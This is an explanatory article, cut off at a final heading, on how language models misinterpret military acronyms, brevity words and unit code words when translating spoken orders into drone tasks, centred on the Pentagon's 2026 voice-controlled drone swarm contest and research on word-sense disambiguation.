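# How language models misread military jargon, brevity codes and coalition languages

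## What is military shorthand, and how does it reach a language model?

Military shorthand is the set of acronyms, code words and narrowly defined terms that armed forces use to shorten their orders. Soldiers developed it to talk to each other. Armed forces are now starting to pass the same wording to language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so that software can turn a person's order into specific tasks for drones, computer programs and staffs. This process is called tasking, and a task that differs from what the person meant is a tasking error. Researchers have seldom measured tasking errors on real military orders. Most of the evidence on how models handle such language comes from vocabulary tests and civilian work, so applying it to the battlefield is an inference.

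Here is an invented order to a team with two armed ground robots:

> Secure the CP at GRANITE, weapons tight.

In plain English, the seven-word message takes twenty-nine words: "protect the command post at the bridge north of the village so that the enemy cannot damage or destroy it, and fire only at targets positively identified as hostile." Brevity matters on a crowded radio channel, and it depends on sender and receiver sharing every definition.

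### Four kinds of wording

An acronym is a set of initials that stands for a phrase. There are only so many combinations of initials, so some stand for more than one phrase. US forces use "CP" for command post, checkpoint and contact point, among other senses. People choose the sense from the context, and the next section covers how a model does it.

"Weapons tight" is a brevity word, a word or fixed pair of words with an agreed military meaning that replaces a longer radio message. Of two related terms, "weapons free" permits fire at anything not identified as friendly, and "weapons hold" permits fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. The three are hard to tell apart from everyday English, and someone who hasn't learned them could easily guess wrong about which is the strictest.

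"Secure" is easy to misread because it looks like ordinary English. It is a doctrinal task verb, which means that military manuals give it a fixed definition. In US Army usage, to secure a place is to keep the enemy from damaging or destroying it, while to "seize" a place is to take possession of it by overwhelming force. A civilian might swap the two verbs in a sentence about a building without anyone noticing, but swapping them in an order would make a platoon do something quite different. In an old joke in the US forces, each service responds differently to an order to secure a building: the Marines assault it, the Army posts guards, the Navy turns off the lights and locks the door, and the Air Force takes out a lease. The Navy's part has some basis in fact, since "secure" can mean "switch off" or "stop" aboard a ship.

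"GRANITE" is an example of unit shorthand, which consists of code words, nicknames and abbreviations that one unit defines, often for one mission. No published glossary contains it, so anyone outside the unit, human or machine, has to get its meaning from the unit.

Different bodies set these meanings. The Joint Staff maintains the US defence dictionary, long titled the *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms*, and revises it as the joint manuals behind it change. A joint office of the US services publishes a new edition of the multi-service brevity publication every few years. The Army defines its task verbs in field manuals, which it also rewrites every few years. NATO keeps its own glossaries, with definitions that member states must agree on in English and French, and a separate list of brevity words. Individual units also have their own standard operating procedures, and their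 mission orders contain code words that may last only a day.

| Kind of wording | In the example | Who fixes the meaning | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | CP | US defence dictionary, NATO glossaries, each service's manuals | Regular revisions |
| Brevity word | weapons tight | Multi-service brevity publication, NATO's brevity list | A new edition every few years |
| Doctrinal task verb | secure | Field manuals, joint and NATO glossaries | Every several years |
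| Unit shorthand | GRANITE | The unit itself | By the mission, sometimes by the day |

Official dictionaries have never covered all military language. Elena Wicker, a historian of US military dictionaries writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, traces privately compiled soldiers' dictionaries back to 1810 and the first official US one to 1944. Since then the Army has cut its list of official terms to an eighth of the 1944 total, while joint terminology grew by 700 percent between 1948 and the early 2000s. Wicker also says there is no single military dialect. Air Force jargon differs from Army jargon, and the joint forces have their own dialect. Within each service, every occupational specialty has its own terms, which people pick up as they move from job to job, so the wording of an order partly reflects its writer's career. A model's good performance on Army infantry wording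 is therefore not evidence that it can handle naval aviation wording.

A word's definition can also change over time. According to the Modern War Institute article, "lethality" entered official doctrine only in October 2022, with the meaning "capability and capacity to destroy", which is wider than the dictionary sense of causing death. A language model learns from text that uses either sense, but text written before that date, and most text written since, uses the ordinary one.

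### Tokens and tool calls

Before a language model can process an order, software splits the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary that often has a hundred thousand entries or more. In a common method, byte-pair encoding, developers start with single bytes or characters, find the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merge it into a new entry, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words become single tokens, as "secure" very likely does, and rare strings break into pieces. An unusual acronym may become several fragments that also appear in unrelated words.

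The model calculates a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, written p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁). Software picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. No step looks up a word's definition. What the model has learned about "secure" is stored in numerical weights that training adjusted over enormous quantities of text, in which the word mostly concerns passwords, loans and doors. The weights also reflect the Army definition, since much US doctrine is public, but as one pattern among many. The meaning of "GRANITE" learned in training is a kind of rock. Developers can make the intended meanings more likely by giving the model a glossary or the mission's list of code words along with the order, because those entries also affect the probabilities.

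Prose does not steer a robot, so the model's output has to take another form. A tool call is structured output in which a model names a software function and fills in its arguments, so that a machine can act on it. Developers give the model a list of available functions with a description of each and the values that each argument may take. For the order above, an invented control program might receive this:

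```
assign_task(
  vehicles = ["robot_1", "robot_2"],
  task = "protect_site",
  site_type = "command_post",
  location = "GRANITE",
  fire_control = "tight"
)
```

Ordinary software, with no language model in it, then reads the call and runs the function. If the model had misread "secure" as "seize" and "CP" as "checkpoint", the second argument would be "seize_site" and the third "checkpoint". That call would be just as well formed, and the software would run it too. The list of functions is also fixed, so the model has to turn every order into one of the available tasks. Unless the developers have added a function for asking the sender a question, the model has no way to express doubt about a word in this format.

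### From order to task

An order passes through five steps on its way to a machine. The boundaries between steps differ from system to system, and some designs combine several steps into one.

The system first receives text that a person has typed or that speech-recognition software has transcribed from a radio or headset. Transcription can introduce errors before the language model processes the text. It may also drop the capital letters that marked GRANITE as a code word.

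The system then has to determine which sense of CP applies, what "weapons tight" permits and where GRANITE is. In a careful design, it does this in an explicit step, perhaps with a lookup in the mission file, and records its interpretation. In a simpler design, the language model goes straight from the order to the tool call, and the only record of its interpretation is the call's arguments. If the robots go to the wrong place, a supervisor then has much less evidence to explain why.

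The third step is choosing the task and its arguments. Public descriptions of this step in actual military requirements are rare, but AI Spectrum India, a trade site, gives one in an undated summary of the Pentagon prize contest described below. It lists converting voice input into a "universal command format", selecting actions from "platform playbooks", and keeping logs for later review. A playbook is presumably a list of what a given type of drone or boat can do. If so, the language model (or whatever else a contestant uses) has to match a commander's sentence to an entry on that list. The summary is thin and unsigned, so its details may be unreliable.

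A person or a program then checks the task. Software can confirm that all the arguments are present, that the vehicle exists and has enough battery, and that the location is inside the permitted area, but these checks don't compare the task with what the commander meant. A silent error is a misreading that produces a valid-looking task and so raises no alarm, as the seize-for-secure call above would. Catching one requires comparing the task with the sender's meaning, for instance through a readback, in which the system repeats the order to the sender, in full or in other words, so that the sender can correct it.

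Finally, the system sends the task to the machine. Military planners cannot count on being able to send a correction a second later, as they could on a civilian network, because an enemy may jam the link. The guidance to companies in the Pentagon contest requires software that works when the connection is intermittent and shows operators how good their communications are, "preventing false assumptions of control", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*. If the link is poor and a misreading gets through the check, the machine may act on it for some time before anyone can stop it.

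### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

People were giving robots orders in ordinary sentences before the current generation of language models. *Team Players*, Strachan's survey of such interfaces for undersea vehicles, describes JUDI, a US Army research system that used statistical classifiers to infer a soldier's intent from speech. University researchers built Word2Wave and OceanChat, which use language models to turn instructions into mission plans for underwater vehicles. Primordial Labs, a company in New Haven, sells a voice interface for unmanned systems. In 2026, plans for such systems became more ambitious.

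On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, opened a contest with up to $100 million in awards. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the goal as technology that translates a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution" (haptic input means touch). The unit's partners were the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to an earlier programme for buying drones in bulk. The software has to work with vehicles from different makers. According to NextGen Defense's summary of the requirements, companies must deliver only software, and it must keep working without access to the cloud, which would rule out sending every order to a large model in a distant data centre.

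The motive for the Pentagon's contest is a shortage of people. Ukrainian units use one operator for each drone, and American commanders cannot spare the troops to do the same, as Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) explains. Earlier Navy trials with groups of robots had involved about a dozen boats in simple manoeuvres, or flights choreographed in advance. The new contest aimed to let one servicemember without special training direct a mixed fleet by talking to it. Applications closed on 25 January, and companies had to be ready for testing within ten days of hearing that they had won a place. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five planned phases over six months, running from software development to real-world trials, with target acquisition and eventually engagement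 in the later phases.

OpenAI's part became public a month after the launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that the company had partnered with two defence technology firms that the Pentagon had selected to compete. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions for the drones, and would have no role in operating the swarm, weapons integration or targeting authority. DroneDJ (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, names Applied Intuition as the bid's leader and says that OpenAI would supply the "mission control" element. The Decoder reports that several defence officials wanted generative AI in general limited to translating commands and kept away from the drones' behaviour.

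A model that only translates cannot pick a target on its own initiative, and the companies can put conventional software and human approval between it and any weapon. But translation is the part that matters here, because it covers the second and third steps above, where "secure" becomes one task or another, and every later step acts on the result. Strachan makes a similar point about the contest, arguing that robots need precise, unambiguous tasking, that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and that a small difference in phrasing could change the meaning of an order. This is his judgement from general experience with such models, and he gives no test results.

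SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together on the entire project, without OpenAI's restriction. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported in April that Google's submission was among the successful ones, but that the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

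In July the department put all its unmanned programmes under one new manager, whose office the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* describes as their "single joint integrator". The next public news of the Orchestrator came on 19 November 2026, when the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL attached to the new manager's office, spoke for it. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the announcement, according to which the evaluation had looked for software that works across many kinds of vehicle and lets operators task, manage and understand them. The announcement named no winners and gave no scores or error rates. Results are to become public when the challenge ends, which on the original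 six-month timetable should have been in the summer. Ten months after the launch, outsiders know that the Pentagon wants spoken orders turned into drone tasks and that large AI companies have offered to help, but not how often the entries got an order wrong.

It is also unclear how much shorthand the entries had to handle. The Defense Innovation Unit release does not mention jargon, acronyms or code words. It quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asking for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". But he wants this so that people can work the way they already command, and commanders do not speak plain language, as the sample orders in the guidance to companies show. One of them, as Breaking Defense quotes it, is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". An echelon left is a formation in which each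 vehicle sits behind and to the left of the one ahead. "1-5" presumably means craft one to five, although on a radio "one-five" could equally be a single call sign. Another sample tells the vehicles to stay where they are, save battery and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Line Bravo is unit shorthand for a line that somebody drew on a map for one mission, and software without the map cannot locate it.

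Army doctrine also encourages officers to use military terms. The Army's manual on staff work used to prohibit jargon entirely, but the current version, as quoted in the Modern War Institute article, has officers communicate "using doctrinally correct military terms and symbols". An officer who follows the manual will address the Orchestrator in the vocabulary that the word "plain" seems to exclude.

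The release also does not mention languages other than English, allied forces, or people who speak English as a second language. Neither do the passages of the guidance quoted in the trade press, although the full guidance may. This is hardly surprising for a contest run by American forces for American operators, but a company could satisfy everything in the release with software that nobody had tried on an order from a Polish or Korean officer.

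## How does a model decide what an acronym stands for?

A language model interprets an acronym based on how often the acronym had each meaning in its training text and which words surround it now. If the intended meaning was rare in training, the surrounding words have to be informative enough to outweigh that rarity, and a brief order contains few surrounding words.

The 2026 edition of NATO's abbreviations glossary gives seven meanings for "AA". Two are common in ground orders, assembly area (where a unit gathers to prepare for an operation) and avenue of approach (a route by which an attacking force can reach its objective). Anti-aircraft is not among the seven, although the glossary has "AAA" for anti-aircraft artillery. The US defence department's list, as reposted in *Official DOD Shortened Word Forms*, has avenue of approach and "assessment agent" but not assembly area, even though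 US Army planners mark assembly areas on their maps with "AA". An older American list, the Joint Military Intelligence College's *Abbreviations and Acronyms*, includes antiaircraft. Air-to-air appears in an unofficial list, veteran.com's *Military Acronyms & Abbreviations*. A developer who gave a model only the US department's list would therefore leave out assembly area, which an American platoon leader could easily mean by "AA".

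### From letters to a meaning

Software first splits the order into tokens, and "AA" is common enough to be a single token in most vocabularies. Each token starts out as a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, so at this stage "AA" has the same vector in an order as it does on a packet of batteries. The model then passes the vectors through many layers, each of which adjusts a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so "AA" ends up with a different vector near "platoon" than near "torch". When the model fills in an argument of a tool call, every word of the order has already affected the probabilities for the next token.

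An idealised formula from probability theory, Bayes' rule, describes the result:

P(sense | context) ∝ P(context | sense) × P(sense)

P(sense), the prior, is how likely a meaning is before anyone looks at the surrounding words. P(context | sense) is how likely those words would be if that were the meaning. Multiplying the two for each candidate meaning, then dividing by the sum of the products for all candidates, gives P(sense | context), the posterior. The formula describes how the model's output would behave if it had learned the statistics of its training text perfectly. The model doesn't carry out this calculation as such.

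Suppose a commander writes "Move to AA BRAVO by 0600" and means an assembly area. Suppose also, for illustration, that AA has only two possible meanings, that the intended one has a prior probability of 0.1, and that the order's wording is five times as likely under that meaning as under the other.

| Meaning | Prior | Relative likelihood of the wording | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
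| Assembly area (intended) | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Avenue of approach | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

The model still picks the wrong meaning, because the wording favours the right one by five to one but the prior odds favoured the wrong one by nine to one. Robots meant to go to the assembly area might then drive onto the route the commander expects the enemy to take. Another clue of the same strength, such as "refuel there", would raise the probability of the right meaning to 0.74 if the two clues were independent, but orders tend to leave out such wording. The outcome also depends on how the rival meanings share the remaining 0.9 of prior probability. If three rivals had 0.3 each, "assembly area" would be the most probable meaning with the same 0.36, against 0.21 for each of the others.

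In general web text, AA mostly refers to batteries, American Airlines or Alcoholics Anonymous. These meanings are probably the least dangerous because they fit hardly any military sentences. AA can also stand for "assembly area" or "avenue of approach", which are harder to tell apart because both appear in sentences about platoons, terrain and movement.

Hospitals have the same problem. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a paper on clinical language software, lists five meanings for "PE". Two of them, pulmonary edema and pulmonary embolism, could both fit a note about a breathless patient. Priors can be far more lopsided than nine to one. In clinical notes, "CCS" nearly always means cubic centimetres and refers to a heart-disease score in fewer than 0.1% of mentions. To overcome that prior, the context would have to favour the score by about a thousand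 to one.

### Evidence that frequency and context compete

Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested this account on "may" and "must". Both words have two senses that matter in an order. "You may withdraw" gives permission, while "the enemy may withdraw" expresses a guess. They averaged a model's internal vectors for each sense into a prototype, then assigned each new example to the nearer prototype. In written American English, about 84% of uses of "must" express obligation or something close to it, and the rest express an inference, as in "he must be at school by now". Given single sentences, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, got 99% of the obligations right but only 8% of the inferences. For "may", where the guessing sense is more common, the bias was toward that sense.

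On a different set of examples, each with a sentence of context written to make the intended sense clear, GPT-2 scored at least 95% on every sense. In one set of recorded conversations, adding up to five earlier remarks raised its score on inferences with "must" from 26% to 75% but lowered its score on obligations from 80% to 69%, so context did not always move the model towards the right answer. A larger model, Pythia, showed the same bias towards the common meaning, but RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides of a gap, largely did not.

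Newer models use context much better. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,861 ordinary English words in context, each with its full list of dictionary senses to choose from. Always choosing the most frequent sense scores 61.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, and the best models from Anthropic and Google were within a point of it. The researchers call these scores a ceiling, because the models didn't have to come up with the senses themselves.

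Model size matters for the Pentagon's drone contest because the software has to run without the cloud. In the same test, Phi 4 Mini, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 64.0%, barely better than always guessing the most common meaning. Gemma 4 31B scored 93.4%. It can also run on an organisation's own machines, but they need to be much more powerful. A good result from a large commercial model is therefore weak evidence of what a drone controller can do offline.

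A definition in the prompt is another form of context. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) describes a translation test in which models received a new meaning for a familiar word. Across five models, including GPT-5.5, 75% of responses used the supplied meaning and 19% kept the familiar one. Models used the supplied meaning 86% of the time when the sentence suited it and 64% when the sentence suited the old meaning. They also used it more often for rare words than for common ones, as the formula predicts, but the gap was only eight points. Larger models did better, and some followed the supplied meaning almost every time.

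In the AA example, the model has learned the right meaning but fails to choose it. Two other failures should be treated separately because better context may not fix them. The model may invent an expansion because it never learned the right one, or it may misread a message that uses the same acronym in two senses.

### How often models choose the right expansion

Programmers abbreviate as heavily as soldiers do, often for readers on a single team. Jiang, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating and Improving ChatGPT-Based Expansion of Abbreviations*, asked GPT-4o to expand 2,253 abbreviations from source code, such as "ww" for "window wrapper". Given only the abbreviated name, it expanded 61% correctly, compared with 89% for a specialised tool. When it also saw three lines of code on either side, it got 87% right. The model is old, but the size of the gain shows how much a little surrounding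 text can help.

*LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) compared several systems on GLADIS, a benchmark in which the average acronym has about 200 candidate expansions. A rule that always picks the most popular expansion scored 53% on general text, 54% on biomedical text and only 12% on scientific text. The best systems, which also used context, reached about 80%, 61% and 47%. In biomedical text, then, using context gained only about seven points over picking the most popular expansion. The language models in this comparison had at most about 30 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may well do better.

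Railway vocabulary is a closer match to military vocabulary. SNCF, the French national railway, supplied passages from its technical rules for a competition called TextMine'26. Each passage had one target acronym and between 2 and 13 possible expansions. "EP", for example, had eleven, including a private siding, a public inquiry, a rainwater drain and a staff interview. Contestants received 492 labelled examples and had to solve 519 more. The test included 95 acronyms that never appeared in the training examples. In 68 of the training examples (13.8%), none of the options was right, so a system also had to be able to reject the whole list.

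*DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. DACE put entries from railway glossaries into the prompt. If the acronym occurred in the training examples, it also included up to six similar passages, balanced so that the model would not default to the most common expansion. For an unfamiliar acronym with similar-looking options, it switched to a stricter prompt that told the model to prefer the more technical match and not to invent meanings. The final version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model marked every option true or false, and software combined the votes.

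The competition scored entries by F1, which combines the share of the system's chosen expansions that were correct with the share of correct expansions that it chose. A perfect score is 1.

| Version of the system | F1 on the final test |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stricter prompt throughout | 0.837 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard prompt throughout | 0.857 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, switching between prompts | 0.885 |
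| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, switching between prompts | 0.894 |
| Full DACE, several models voting | 0.907 |

The second-placed team scored 0.881 and the eighth 0.781. With the standard prompt alone, the model often made what the researchers call frequency-biased errors on unseen acronyms, as in the AA example. The stricter prompt reduced some errors but caused others because it gave the model fewer worked examples. Switching between the two prompts gained nearly four points, and voting added a little over one. The comparison doesn't isolate the glossary, so its contribution is unknown.

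A military order would be harder than these passages in at least two ways. SNCF gave the models a list of options, so they didn't have to come up with the expansion themselves. Some of the sample passages are also lists of abbreviations that include "EP embranchement particulier" (private siding), so the answer is in the text. But the answer key seems to contain mistakes, since it marks every option false for one passage that spells out the correct expansion. Such errors can make a model look worse than it is. When lexicographers corrected the labels in the dictionary test that Philippov and colleagues built on, GPT-5.5's score rose from 85.4% to 95.6%, though its answers hadn't changed.

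Clinical results from a year earlier were more mixed. GPT-4 did well on English medical acronyms without special training but much worse on German and Portuguese ones, according to Hribach and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Kugic and colleagues. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a NATO exploratory team stressed the importance of accurate knowledge of military language and jargon, but there is little measurement of how well models interpret military acronyms. DACE suggests that a well-equipped system could resolve most acronyms from a fixed list, though its error rate would still be worrying if vehicle movements depended on the answers.

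### Invented expansions

A model that has not learned what an acronym stands for can still produce a fluent expansion. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of AI answers about research papers, gives an example from acoustics in which an expert asked about "BVI noise". BVI stands for blade vortex interaction, which occurs when a helicopter's rotor blade meets the swirl of air left by another blade. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed the wrong type of sound source. Its explanation was internally consistent and might have convinced a non-expert. Such an answer alone does not show whether the model had never learned the term or had learned it and failed to use it.

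Jiang and colleagues added a check that discards any expansion that doesn't contain the abbreviation's letters in order, and gained two points of precision. Such a check would have rejected "boundary value problem", which doesn't contain the letter I. But it can't catch a real meaning that is wrong in context. It would pass "avenue of approach" for AA every time, even where AA means something else.

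A tasking system also needs identifiers, such as the code for a place on a map, and models invent those too. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of their codes did not exist in the current US release. They invented the most codes for short abbreviations for blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW. When the researchers marked the phrases in advance, valid codes existed for all 100 of the phrases with the highest rates of invention, so a lack of correct answers does not explain the errors. How often a phrase occurred made no measurable difference.

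The models may have understood the abbreviations even when they gave the wrong code. GPT-5.2, for example, sometimes gave a code for MCV that was correct in a different medical vocabulary. Around 4% of the codes were real but out of date. Models could make the same error with military terms when armed forces regularly revise their dictionaries, because training text contains both old and new editions without labels.

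The researchers then had software search for the five closest codes and let the model choose among them. Invented codes almost disappeared, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each Claude model, but the share of answers that matched the reference fell from around 70% to between 16% and 20%. These accuracy figures are less trustworthy than the counts of nonexistent codes because the reference came partly from the company's own product. The researchers also had not tried to tune the search. Even so, this would be a bad trade for tasking, because ordinary software can reject a code that doesn't exist but wouldn't notice a valid code for the wrong thing.

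### One message, two meanings

In another invented order, "Leave AA BRAVO at 0500 and block AA 2," a soldier would read the first AA as an assembly area and the second as an avenue of approach. The formula applies to each occurrence separately, with different surrounding words, so a model could get both right. But in most writing an acronym keeps one meaning throughout. Training on such writing probably makes a model more likely to repeat its first reading, which becomes part of the context for the second.

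Conventional software can make this worse by replacing every AA with the same expansion before the order reaches the model, which guarantees a mistake in this example. It is unclear how often models make this mistake on their own, because the acronym tests above score one occurrence at a time. In the railway competition, each passage had only one target acronym.

### Do models notice ambiguity?

A wrong guess would matter less if it were labelled as a guess, but in early tests models handled ambiguity poorly. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 spell out the possible readings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted 32% of its attempts, compared with about 90% of those written by people. In *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024) put 1,000 ambiguous questions to GPT-4o. On a scale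 where 1 means identical, its answers had an average similarity to the reference answers of 0.76, which rose to 0.86 when people reworded the questions to remove the ambiguity. Having the model add its own clarifying context raised the score by only 0.03, partly because it sometimes added the wrong context.

More recent work suggests that smaller models, at least, still have this problem. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 5,712 Chinese sentences, 2,414 of them ambiguous, and asked twelve models to identify the ambiguous ones. Most of the models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, did about as well as random guessing. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped. The researchers examined one model's reasoning and found that, when it failed, the model had overlooked the ambiguity, blamed it on the wrong part of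 the sentence, or settled on one reading too early. The sentences were ambiguous in their grammar, so the results apply only loosely to acronyms.

A model can also choose a meaning when none of the available ones fits. Haffoudhi and colleagues tested this by having models match phrases about job skills to an official list. Of 1,824 phrases, 813 had no matching entry, and models were allowed to answer "none of the candidates". Magistral Small gave that answer for only 5% to 7% of those 813 phrases. The best model, Qwen3-30B, did so for 28% to 39%, depending on how the software had gathered the candidates. A program that answered "none" to everything would have had higher overall accuracy than every system in the comparison. A model would need to recognize that no candidate fits if an order used AA for an assembly area and the reference list omitted that meaning.

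Some high scores come from tests that don't let models express doubt. Philippov and colleagues' main prompt includes the instruction "Do not hedge", and every model has to choose a sense for every word. Their 95% score is evidence of good choices, but it doesn't show whether a model would ask the sender when a meaning is unclear.

Variation in a model's answers may be a better signal of ambiguity. When Mo and colleagues had models translate the same Chinese sentence into English repeatedly, the translations varied more in meaning for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. Software could look for that variation even if the model's answer to a direct question would indicate no ambiguity. However, they also found that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, reduced the variation and made the models overconfident. In the AA example, a model that sampled its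 answers according to the formula would output "assembly area" about a third of the time, often enough for a program to detect the disagreement, while an overconfident model might output "avenue of approach" on nearly every run.

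## Can a model follow brevity words and a unit's own code words?

A model can probably follow brevity words and a unit's own code words if its prompt defines them and nothing nearby suggests another meaning, but no one seems to have published a test of this on military orders. In civilian experiments, recent models usually adopt a supplied definition but sometimes revert to the everyday one.

Those slips are harder to spot than the acronym errors in the previous section. A reader who doesn't know "AA" can tell that it needs decoding because it isn't an English word. But "repeat" and "splash" usually make sense in a sentence with their everyday meanings, so a model that never learned the military definitions can still produce a complete and plausible reading.

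### How brevity words work

*The Principles of Brevity*, part of a guide for US Air Force test pilots, sorts brevity words into three types. Directive words give an order, such as "hook left" for a 180-degree turn to the left. Informative words describe something, such as "Winchester", which means that the speaker has no weapons left to fire. Requests are for information that the other person must provide, such as "picture" for a description of the aircraft in the area.

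For software that turns speech into tasks, the type of a word matters as much as its meaning. A directive should produce a task, an informative word should update a record, and a request should produce a reply. The everyday sense of a word often suggests the wrong type. In the current US list, ALSSA's *Brevity* (2025), "attack" is an informative call, meaning the speaker's aircraft have committed to striking a particular ground target. A model that took it as an order might send other aircraft to join in. "Roger" confirms only that a message arrived, but most civilians would take it as a promise to comply. A few words can be used either as an order or as a report, such as "Redwood hot" for the start of ground-based missile fire into airspace where friendly fighters are operating.

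Some words also carry unstated duties, which the test pilots' guide calls contracts. For example, a wingman announces that he is "in right" and his leader replies "press". The guide's plain-English version of that reply is 44 words long. The leader approves the attack and agrees to keep watching for other threats, to stop the target from gaining an advantage over the wingman, and to avoid colliding with him. A model that translated "press" as "continue" would convey the general meaning but omit all three duties, which a drone acting as leader would have to perform.

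Fixed word order makes brevity words easier for a model to follow. "Check" is followed by a number and a direction, so "check 30 left" means "turn 30 degrees left". "Bent" comes after the name of whatever has broken. Conventional software could recognise these patterns without a language model, as long as speakers stick to them.

### How the official list changes

Anyone who uses the US list can propose a change by citing the page and giving a reason. The April 2025 edition, which replaced one from March 2023, added 22 terms, dropped one ("hush") and changed or clarified 26. It also marks the entries that NATO defines differently or doesn't have.

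Some of these changes could mislead a model that learned from older text. "Rolex" followed by a number of minutes shifts the timetable of a whole mission. The 2025 edition revised the entry to specify that the shift is always later, and added "leeroy" for a shift to an earlier time. A model that had never seen "leeroy" as a brevity word would have to guess, and its everyday associations (a man's name, or a video-game joke about charging in early) might or might not help.

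The meaning of "rifle" has changed too. *Multiservice Codes Applicable to Flight Test*, from the USAF Test Pilot School, seems to draw on an older edition and defines it as the launch of a friendly air-to-surface missile. The 2025 entry covers short-range air-to-surface munitions in general (under about 100 nautical miles), and "long rifle" is now a separate term. "Gadget" appears in the school's tables, but the 2025 edition lists it as an addition, so an edition in between had presumably removed it.

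### "Repeat" and "splash"

An artillery observer watches where shells land and radios corrections to the gun crews. When the observer says "repeat", the crews fire again in the same way at the same target. This is why armies teach radio operators to use "say again" when they miss a message.

| Word and speaker | Everyday reading | Military reading | Task that should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat", observer to guns | Say that again | Fire again, with the same method and volume of fire | Another round or volley |
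| "Splash", pilot | Something fell into water | A weapon has hit the target with the desired effect | Record the hit and stop assigning weapons to the target |
| "Splash", guns to observer | Something fell into water | A shell will land in about five seconds | Point a camera at the target now |

A model could get "repeat" wrong in two ways. If it applied the everyday sense to an observer's call for another volley, it would play back the last message while the guns stayed silent. That would waste time, but the observer would hear the wrong response and could correct it. The opposite error is more dangerous, and better military vocabulary would make it more likely. If a tired soldier missed a message on an artillery channel and said "repeat" instead of "say again", a model that applied the official definition might order another volley. That definition covers only surface-to-surface fire, so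 the system also needs to take the type of channel into account.

The meaning of "splash" depends on who is speaking. If software mistook the gun crew's warning for a pilot's report of a hit, it would record the hit while the shell was still in the air, and it might release the drone meant to watch the impact. The software wouldn't flag the error, because a hit is a valid entry. A bare transcript doesn't identify the speaker, so the system has to give the model that information separately.

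Even the speaker's role doesn't always show which meaning of "splash" is intended. The official list gives both meanings for surface-to-air fire, so a missile crew could intend either. The test pilot school's tables add a third meaning for weapons dropped from aircraft onto ground targets, which is only that the weapon has landed. A bomb that landed in an empty field would count as a splash under those tables but not under the 2025 definition, which requires an observed hit.

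### When only the mission document has the meaning

Many entries in the official list leave details for planners to specify. "Red" means that an aircraft has too few weapons or too little fuel to continue its mission, but planners set the thresholds. "Toggle" means that the crew should make the setting change specified in the briefing. A model that had memorised the entire list would still need the briefing to act on "toggle".

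"Terminate" is riskier. Its official meaning is to break off a local engagement in training without stopping the wider exercise. The school's guide warns that in flight tests it means whatever the team has agreed, which usually differs from the standard definition. The guide advises particular care when an aircraft has a flight termination system, which brings down a vehicle that has gone out of control. It attributes confusion over urgent calls partly to training, since aircrew often learned the words in operational units and range staff learned them in testing.

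A unit's own code words do not appear in any official glossary. The surrounding text may suggest that GRANITE is a place vehicles can reach and hold, but not which of three bridges it is. The model has to find the definition in a mission document in its prompt and use it instead of the meaning it learned in training. It can fail by overlooking the definition or by reverting to the usual meaning.

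### Experiments on redefined words

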